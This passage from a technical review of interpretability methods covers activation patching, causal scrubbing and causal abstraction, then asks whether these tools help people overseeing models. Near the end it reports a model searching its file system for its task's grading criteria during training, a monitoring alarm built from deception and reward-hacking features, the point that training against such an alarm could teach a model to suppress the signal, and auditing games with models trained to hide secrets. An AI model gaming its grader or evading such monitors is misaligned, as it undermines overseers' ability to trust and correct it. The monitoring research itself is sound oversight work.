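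Noising underrates some of the heads that write the answer, but denoising underrates the heads that keep them from copying the wrong name. Head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name, has the second-largest noising effect, 1.08, but a denoising effect of only 0.02. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring the signal about repetition does not help the Name Movers copy "Mary".

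### When the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two effects across all the heads in each of several models. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new names. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 on the three-name version. The lowest value was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on a task where the model must complete the year an event ended, which has to be later than the year it began.

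Similar prompts give similar rankings because the interaction (INT) depends on how much the component changes between the prompts, how much its bypass changes, and how nonlinear the later layers are. If the later layers are linear over the relevant range, INT is zero. For a simple nonlinear case, suppose the output is M × B, where M is the component and B is the bypass, and both equal 4 on the clean prompt.

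| Value of M and B on the corrupted prompt | Noising effect | Denoising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 − 8 = 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 − 12 = 4 | 12 − 9 = 3 | 1 |

Halving the change in M and B cuts the interaction to a quarter, so the two effects move closer together.

Closer agreement doesn't make the ranking more complete. With swapped names, the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name, so patching reveals little about the heads that detect repetition. Head 5.5 ranks second by noising with three new names, but drops out of the top 26 with swapped names. Some researchers check their methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because they know in advance how these work. These tests can also give false reassurance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs.

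### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. That is manageable for 144 heads but expensive for millions of neurons or features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using the gradient of the output with respect to each activation:

Noising effect ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · ∂Y/∂M, with the gradient taken on the clean run

This takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose a later layer outputs x when x is between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 when x is higher. If x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the true noising effect is 1. But the gradient at x = 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

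Heimersheim and Nanda suggest such approximations for speeding up searches in large models. Researchers can use them to choose which components to patch exactly, but this won't recover components that the approximation missed. Redundancy is a problem for attribution patching too. When it uses the gradient from the clean run, it approximates the effect of noising, which can be small for an important head if other heads can do the same job.

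### Activations the model would never produce

Patching can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. In the OR gate, for example, A and B are both on for one prompt and both off for the other, but patching A creates a state with only one of them on. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They also measured activations in real models under three common kinds of intervention, and found that all three shifted the activations away from their natural distribution.

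This can make a patch appear to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns inputs to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. They then took two class B inputs and added the average difference between the classes to their activations. Both inputs switched to class A, one through the first unit and the other only through the third. The second result shows that the network can produce the answer "A" through the third unit, but not that it normally does.

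Unnatural activations are not always a problem. If the next layer isn't affected by the direction an activation has moved in, the patch doesn't change what that layer computes. In other cases, the effect appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the small network, the same patch produced class A in one context and class C in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far patched activations stray from natural ones and repeating the patch in different contexts.

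Grant and colleagues also tested a remedy for methods that learn which part of an activation to patch. They added a training objective that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations that represent the same values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. They note that the objective reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

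The choice of patch matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activations from a real corrupted prompt over zeros or added noise, partly because real activations tend to keep the model closer to its normal states.

### The dispute over patching a single direction

Researchers can also patch one direction in an activation and leave the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as expected by activating a normally inactive pathway.

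Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output therefore equals x, and the third value carries it. The first value is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Suppose that a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two values, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in the disconnected value between the two runs to change the dormant value. The network therefore seems to store x in the patched direction, although the patch did not change the third value.

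Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. This method trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They applied it to the MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

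| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. "Disconnected" there means only that the Name Movers do not use that part to compute where to attend. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction is genuine and that the MLP direction is an "interpretability illusion".

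Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. They argue that such directions are real facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for illusions also rules out good explanations. In the toy network, they took the direction that everyone accepts and removed its disconnected part, the third value. Patching what remained changed the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

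That figure depends on a choice of scale. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues used the shortened version. Scaling it back to length 1, as the original paper's definition of a patch requires, gives an output of 5. But the suspicious direction also gives 5 when rescaled, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the accepted direction does without rescaling. The test therefore cannot identify the illusion in the toy network at either scale. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in that example, because rotating the hidden values makes the suspicious direction play the role of the accepted one.

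The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger, but it relies on treating the MLP as a meaningful unit. The whole MLP might have no effect because it contains two real signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen often, and they found directions with even stronger effects after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This suggests the search for directions can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing about the task.

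Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A patch can indeed reduce the logit difference by a large percentage without changing the answer. For example, if the right and wrong names share all the probability, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

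Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that changed the answer in at least 70% of cases. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because every later component at that position has to read from it. They also recommend checking a direction by some means other than its effect on the output.

### Scores that depend on the ablation method

Researchers usually score a whole circuit by disabling, or ablating, every component outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The score depends partly on how they disable those components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in 2024 that such scores are not robust, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that circuit evaluations vary a lot between ablation methods.

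When studying the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value. They instead replaced activations with their averages over prompts with three names, which removed information about who was who but kept the grammar. Measured this way, the circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference.

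Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with those from one corrupted prompt at a time, and the logit difference fell by 1.44. If the full model's average was again about 3.56, the circuit preserved only about 60% of the logit difference. Besides using a different ablation method, Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept the 26 heads at every position in the sentence, whereas Wang and colleagues kept each head only at certain positions. The score was lower even though keeping more of the model might be expected to raise it.

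A single patching score can be hard to interpret because a head's contribution to the task can depend on the state of other heads. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

### What a successful patch licenses

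A successful patch shows that replacing a particular activation with a particular value changed a particular measure on the prompts tested. The choice of measure can affect the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They generally prefer the logit difference, but it can mislead in denoising. The corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking each logit separately can reveal this.

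The pair of prompts determines which information the patch can trace. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

A successful patch also does not rule out other causes, such as a backup component or an earlier component whose result the patched one passes on. To support the claim that a set of components is the complete mechanism, researchers need to test the hypothesis as a whole.

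The result may also fail to carry over to slightly different prompts. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the two names were introduced and before John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the original prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The circuit had helped them predict a failure, although they acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without it. In the new prompts, the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which they could not have done in the original experiments because none of those prompts repeated the right answer.

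## How can a complete explanation of a model's computation be tested?

Activation patching usually tests one component, or one set of components, at a time. A complete explanation describes which parts of a model matter, what each of them computes, and how they combine to produce the output. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, introduced a way to test all these claims together. The method resamples every activation that, according to the explanation, can vary without changing the behaviour, then measures how well the model still performs.

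### The algorithm

To state a hypothesis, a researcher first writes the model as a graph, where each node is a computation and each arrow carries a result to a later node. The researcher then draws a smaller graph of steps that a person can understand, such as "is this number above 3?", and matches each of its nodes to a node in the model. The hypothesis must specify where the model encodes a value, but need not specify how.

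Two inputs are interchangeable at a node if the smaller graph gives them the same value there. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset. Its correct answer will be used to score the output.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. At each node in the hypothesis, draw a random input that is interchangeable with the current one, and continue backwards from the new input.
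3. For anything the hypothesis leaves out, take the activation from a completely random input.
4. Run the model on this mixture of activations and record the loss, a number that is higher when the output is worse.
5. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses.

If a component feeds several later parts of the model, each route can get its own input, as though the model had a separate copy of the component for each route. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

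The result is usually reported as the loss recovered:

Loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

Here, L_random is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed model does as well as the original on average, and 0% means that it does no better than shuffled outputs. The score can also be negative or above 100%.

### A worked example with three dice

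*Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the method with a model that checks whether either of its first two inputs is above 3 and ignores the third. Suppose the inputs are three independent dice rolls. Component A is 1 if the first die is above 3, B is 1 if the second die is above 3, and C processes the third die. The model outputs 1 if A or B is 1, which is always correct. If the loss is the fraction of wrong outputs, the original loss is 0. Three quarters of the outputs are 1, so shuffling them gives a loss of 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.375.

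A test of the correct hypothesis might start with the reference (5, 2, 6), whose answer is 1. At the output, the algorithm may switch to any other roll with the answer 1, such as (2, 6, 1). To match that roll, it then takes A from a roll whose first die is 3 or lower and B from a roll whose second die is above 3. It takes C from any roll. A is 0 and B is 1, so the output is still 1. The output matches the reference's answer for every other reference too, so the hypothesis recovers all the loss. The table compares it with three false hypotheses.

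| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The output is 1 if A or B is 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Only A matters | 0.25 | 33% |
| The output is 1 only if A and B are both 1 | 0.333 | 11% |
| As in the first row, but A checks the second die and B the first | 0.375 | 0% |

The second hypothesis leaves out B, so B's activation comes from a random roll. Half the time, the first die is 3 or lower and the correct answer depends on the second die. The random B is then wrong half the time, which gives a loss of 0.25.

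The third hypothesis has the right components but the wrong rule for combining them. It treats (2, 2), (5, 2) and (2, 5) as interchangeable because none of them has both dice above 3. But the correct answer is 0 for (2, 2) and 1 for the other two, so swapping (2, 2) with either of them causes errors.

### Balanced brackets

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested an explanation of a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly. From previous analysis, they believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and that head 2.1 checks whether every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the string.

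| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 1. The two checks above | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 2. As 1, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 3. As 2, plus where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information and how it is encoded | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 4. As 2, plus what head 2.1 reads at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
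| 5. As 4, with a corrected measure of the proportion of opening brackets | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 6. Hypotheses 3 and 5 combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The first hypothesis's score of 88% did not show what the hypothesis was missing. The researchers found the answer by plotting the heads' outputs, which showed that head 2.0 treats a string like ")(()" as unbalanced although its counts match. The simple counting check and the fuller one agree on most strings, so a hypothesis that uses the wrong one scores only slightly lower. Causal scrubbing is therefore weak at detecting when a hypothesis names an attribute that correlates strongly with the one the model uses.

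The scores fell as the hypotheses became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. Some of the added claims are also less well supported than one would think from their scores. A version of the third hypothesis, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their count from head 0.0, scored 88%. When the researchers replaced head 0.0's output on those routes with its output on a random string, the score was still 84%. Only the 4-point difference is evidence that head 0.0 matters there, though the researchers consider it significant.

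The final score of 72% is also lower than a program could get by ignoring its input. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that always reports a 26% chance of balance has a loss of about 0.57, which scores 87% on this scale. The scrubbed model still retains some of what the original computed, since it is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high because it is often confident and wrong. Redwood's researchers expect that recalibrating its probabilities would make its loss much lower than the constant program's.

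### Refining an account of induction

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. Suppose a text contains "Dursley" twice, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". After the second "urs", the model can predict "ley" by finding what followed the first one. Heads that do this are called induction heads. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so "ley" is marked "urs". An induction head in the second layer then finds the token marked "urs" and copies that token, "ley".

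Giving activations from a different text to the induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction was likely to help. A hypothesis's score in this study is the share of that 0.053 increase that it avoids. The bracket scores take shuffled outputs as zero, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

The researchers tested three inputs to the induction heads (the query, keys and values), first separately and then together. A head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to find matches, then copies information from the values of the matching tokens.

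| Hypothesis | Query | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. As 1, but queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. As 2, but leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but treat three first-layer heads as always attending to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

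The standard account was least accurate for queries. Induction heads in this model do more than look up the current token, and the improvement from the second refinement suggests they also match the tokens before it. The researchers were happy with the third refinement's score but found it too vague about what the four heads do. The fourth refinement is more specific and scores only 5 points lower.

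In every row, the joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. One would expect this if an induction head needs all three inputs to work. Testing each part of an explanation separately can therefore make the whole look better than it is.

One of the researchers later wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The researcher thought a score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but that an explanation with a lower score could be good enough or nearly useless. The researcher proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing*, one commenter worried that the method's standard is too strict for a genuine circuit to meet. In a later review there, one of the researchers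 treated the low scores as evidence against the explanations and said they were part of why the team stopped doing interpretability research.

### Predicting the output after a swap

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The theory treats both as causal models. Each variable in the algorithm stands for part of the network, which can be a group of activations or a direction spread across many of them.

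Researchers test such an account with interchange interventions. They patch one part of the network, M, from a run on a source input s into a run on a base input b, make the matching swap in the algorithm, and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the two agree:

Accuracy = P[ N(b, with M set to its value on s) = H(b, with V set to its value on s) ]

N is the network, H is the algorithm, and V is the variable that M is supposed to represent. In the dice example, the base (2, 1, 5) gives 0. If A's value comes from the source (6, 1, 2), the algorithm predicts that the output will become 1, and the network passes only if its output also becomes 1.

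Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour, whereas interchange interventions also include swaps that should change it. This difference matters when a hypothesis includes a part that has no effect. Suppose the dice model has a spare component, E, that also checks the first die but is connected to nothing. A researcher wrongly claims that the output is 1 if E or B is 1, and lists A as a part whose value must be preserved. Causal scrubbing preserves the values of A, B and E, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. An interchange intervention on E exposes the mistake, because the output should change under the claimed algorithm but the network's output stays the same.

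Researchers who swap only the parts that an algorithm names may overlook parts that it leaves out. Causal scrubbing randomises the omitted parts by default. Swaps that should change the output can also put the network in a state that no input would produce, as patching can. One reply in the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing* gives this as a reason for caution, because a correct hypothesis might then fail the test.

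### How a false hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so errors can cancel. Suppose a model should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. A researcher wrongly claims that the model ignores it. Scrubbing then replaces the last number with one from another list:

- Half the time, the number stays the same and the error is still 2.
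- A quarter of the time, −1 replaces 1, which lowers the answer by 2 and makes it correct.
- A quarter of the time, 1 replaces −1, which raises the error to 4.

The average error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, the same as before, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing outputs list by list would reveal the problem. Such cancellation is more likely when the original model makes many mistakes, because swaps can then improve more of its answers.

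A hypothesis can even make a model look better than it is by introducing the correct answers. In one hypothetical game, a model must guess a random-looking bit. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, but the model can pass for 0. A model that cannot work out the bit should guess in easy rounds and pass in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points per round. If a researcher claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds, scrubbing a hard round will half the time substitute an easy round in which the model happened to guess the hard round's correct bit. The average rises to about 2.6 points, although the hypothesis is false.

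As a remedy, *Causal Scrubbing* proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. For example, the opponent could specify that the model passes in hard rounds, and the extra points would disappear.

Vague hypotheses pass more easily than specific ones. At the extreme, a researcher can claim only that the bracket model's output shows whether a string is balanced. The algorithm may then swap outputs only between strings with the same answer, which gives the same loss as the original model. The hypothesis gets a perfect score without explaining how the model reaches its answer. Similarly, if the hypothesis is that part of a network sorts a list, the test cannot distinguish between two sorting methods that always give the same result. A high score is therefore more impressive when the hypothesis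 permits many swaps.

The score also depends on the inputs. With independent dice, the claim that A checks the second die and B checks the first recovered 0%. If the first two dice always show the same number, it recovers 100%, because any roll that matches on one die also matches on the other. The model has not changed, but the dataset no longer contains the rolls that would refute the claim. A confounder can therefore mislead researchers even when they intervene, if it is present in all the data they draw replacement activations from.

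### When the mapping does the work

To test an algorithm with interchange interventions, researchers need a mapping between its variables and the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. They also obtained 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

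A sufficiently complex mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can perform the computation itself. Suppose a layer has different activations for every input. A huge lookup table could then identify the input from the activations and list the value of every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, it could supply whichever activations make the network give the output that the algorithm predicts. The test would succeed because of the table, even if the network had learned nothing.

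The usual response is to restrict the mapping. For example, distributed alignment search allows only linear directions in the activations. A linear mapping cannot hold an arbitrary lookup table, so the search can fail, and its success is evidence about the network. But the restriction assumes that the network encodes variables linearly, which may be wrong for concepts arranged along a curve. Sutter and colleagues argue that without such an assumption there is no principled way to balance a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy. Makelov and colleagues found that even a linear search can succeed in a layer with random weights, so repeating the search on an untrained network is a useful check.

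### How Llama adds months

A mapping is also more convincing if it predicts the results of swaps that researchers did not use to find it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test to study how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model represents months in a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six steps around the circle. Or it might add 6 to 8, August's number, and convert 14 into February.

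The researchers ran distributed alignment search separately on questions about months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. In the three calendar and clock tasks, it isolated the starting point and the number of steps just before the layer 18 MLP, with over 95% interchange intervention accuracy. Immediately after that MLP, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs.

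They then swapped activations between tasks. If the model adds ordinary numbers, patching from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce "February", and patching from the August question into an ordinary sum should produce 14. At layer 18, patches from sums gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks, and for months they worked about as often as the unpatched model answers correctly. Patches from month questions into sums gave the predicted number over 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

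The second experiment separates the two explanations particularly well. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would be the same point on a circle of months. But patching them into ordinary sums made the model give different numbers. The patches also showed that in 63% of the interventions on questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had still computed the correct sum. The error must often come later, when the model converts the sum into a month.

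This is strong evidence that Llama computes an ordinary sum, but it is not a complete account. Many patches did not give the predicted output. When Feucht and colleagues steered the model's representation of the sum directly, they had to scale up the relevant features tenfold, and they suggest these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

### Statistical tests and competing circuits

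Researchers have also proposed circuits without specifying what every part computes. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests of three criteria for a good circuit. The circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should depend on the circuit and not on the rest of the model, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. They tested six circuits from the literature. Circuits built into a model by hand met all three criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

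Some of the tests compare a circuit with randomly chosen ones. This is useful because a large random circuit may also preserve much of a model's behaviour. But it is a fairly weak test, since a circuit can do better than nearly all random circuits and still differ noticeably from the full model.

More than one circuit may pass the same tests. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logical functions, for which they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, they found that several could match the same network and that one could match different parts of it.

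This can happen when a model has redundant components. Suppose the dice model has two identical components, A₁ and A₂, that check the first die, and the output is 1 if A₁, A₂ or B is 1. A circuit of A₁ and B reproduces every output when a researcher sets everything outside it to 0, and so does a circuit of A₂ and B. Each circuit therefore looks like a complete explanation, and the copy it leaves out looks unnecessary.

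Causal scrubbing does better here. If the hypothesis leaves out A₂, scrubbing takes A₂'s value from a random roll. When the first two dice are both 3 or lower, which happens a quarter of the time, a random A₂ gives the wrong answer half the time. The loss is therefore 0.125, and each pair recovers only 67%, while a hypothesis with all three components recovers 100%. But scrubbing cannot distinguish two descriptions that permit exactly the same swaps, such as "A₁ detects a high roll" and "A₁ detects the absence of a low roll". The choice between those two makes no difference, but it matters more when two descriptions agree on every input in the dataset and would predict different behaviour on other inputs, as with the two dice that always match.

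## When do correlational explanations mislead the people overseeing a model?

The people who oversee a model decide whether to release it, what to fix and which outputs to check. A correlational explanation is good enough for some of these decisions, but it can mislead when the decision depends on what would happen if something changed. In the invented example, the auditor's finding about friendly replies predicts average scores on similar replies. But replies from curt writers who spell carefully score 2 points instead of the expected 0.6. The finding also suggests the wrong fix, because training the reward model to ignore tone would achieve nothing.

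### When a correlation is enough

A correlation is enough for an alarm, as in the thermometer example. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used such an alarm while training Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). Anthropic chose sparse autoencoder features that matched concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then measured their activity in samples of training transcripts. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic removed groups in which, for example, Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept. Researchers then read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

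In one flagged transcript, the model searched a file system for its task's grading criteria while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. A person could read the transcript and see what the model had done, so Anthropic did not need to know whether the feature caused the search.

Such an alarm is reliable only on familiar data. When Anthropic looked for signs that the model suspected a test, it found them in only 7 of about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions, but it warned that false detections might be more common in higher-stakes work. Optimising against the alarm could also break the correlation. Anthropic never used the features' activity as a direct training signal. If it had, the model might have learned to suppress this activity without behaving any better.

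### How CHIVE finds causes in real conversations

An overseer who wants to know why a model did something needs more than an alarm. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help with this. They judged explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict what the model would do on altered inputs. To get enough test cases, they built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

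1. **Sample:** run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen:** have a language model read the responses, flag unexpected behaviour, and write a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a response.
3. **Investigate:** have an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
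4. **Verify:** have a separate judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down, and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and left the calculation unchanged.

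Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This is good evidence that the names caused most of the errors on this prompt.

Some causes would be harder to guess. In another conversation, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused a model to turn a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story remained a comedy.

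The agent's written explanations can still be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues scored the tools only against the measured effects of the edits.

### A test of three tools that read activations

In the test, a second AI agent, the predictor, saw the conversation, a description of the behaviour and its frequency, and a proposed edit to the prompt. It estimated the probability that the edit would change the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim that an edit mattered counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these two thresholds reduced the number of labels that were wrong by chance. Renaming the parameters of randomNum changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim that this edit mattered was true. The false claims were plausible too, because the investigating agent had thought them worth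 testing.

Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes each activation in ordinary sentences, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features with their labels. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
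|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved Gemini's predictions over reading the conversation alone, and two made them much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and had another AI model optimise the prompts and settings overnight, but neither helped.

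The predictors made some use of the tools, and in some cases the tools helped. When a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations contained no sign that it distinguished models that generate text from those that do not. The predictor correctly lowered its estimated probability that the edit would matter from 50% to 25%.

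In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. Gemma had copied a default value from the instructions for an unrelated tool, and changing that value eliminated the behaviour. The predictor got this right without the descriptions, but when given them it concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known example, because they mentioned famous streamers and xqc is one.

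Overall, the descriptions made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

To find out why the tools did not help, Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language descriptions for 479 true claims. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but the predictor already had the conversation, which contained both. The descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information, but adding them to the predictions based on the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

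### How far the result extends

The tools were read-only. If the predictor had been able to edit the prompt, it could have run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and changing the activations would have been close to running it. The study therefore provides no evidence about the value of steering or patching. It also does not show that the activations lack the causal information, because better tools might extract it. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

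The behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. The researchers kept only claims with a concrete mechanism. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Still, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that failing on simple cases is not an encouraging sign for harder ones.

The same kinds of tools did help in earlier studies called auditing games, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and an auditor tried to discover it. A hidden word can show up in the activations even though it isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt. The auditor has to work out which of many visible details mattered, and a tool that names the same details again is little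 help.

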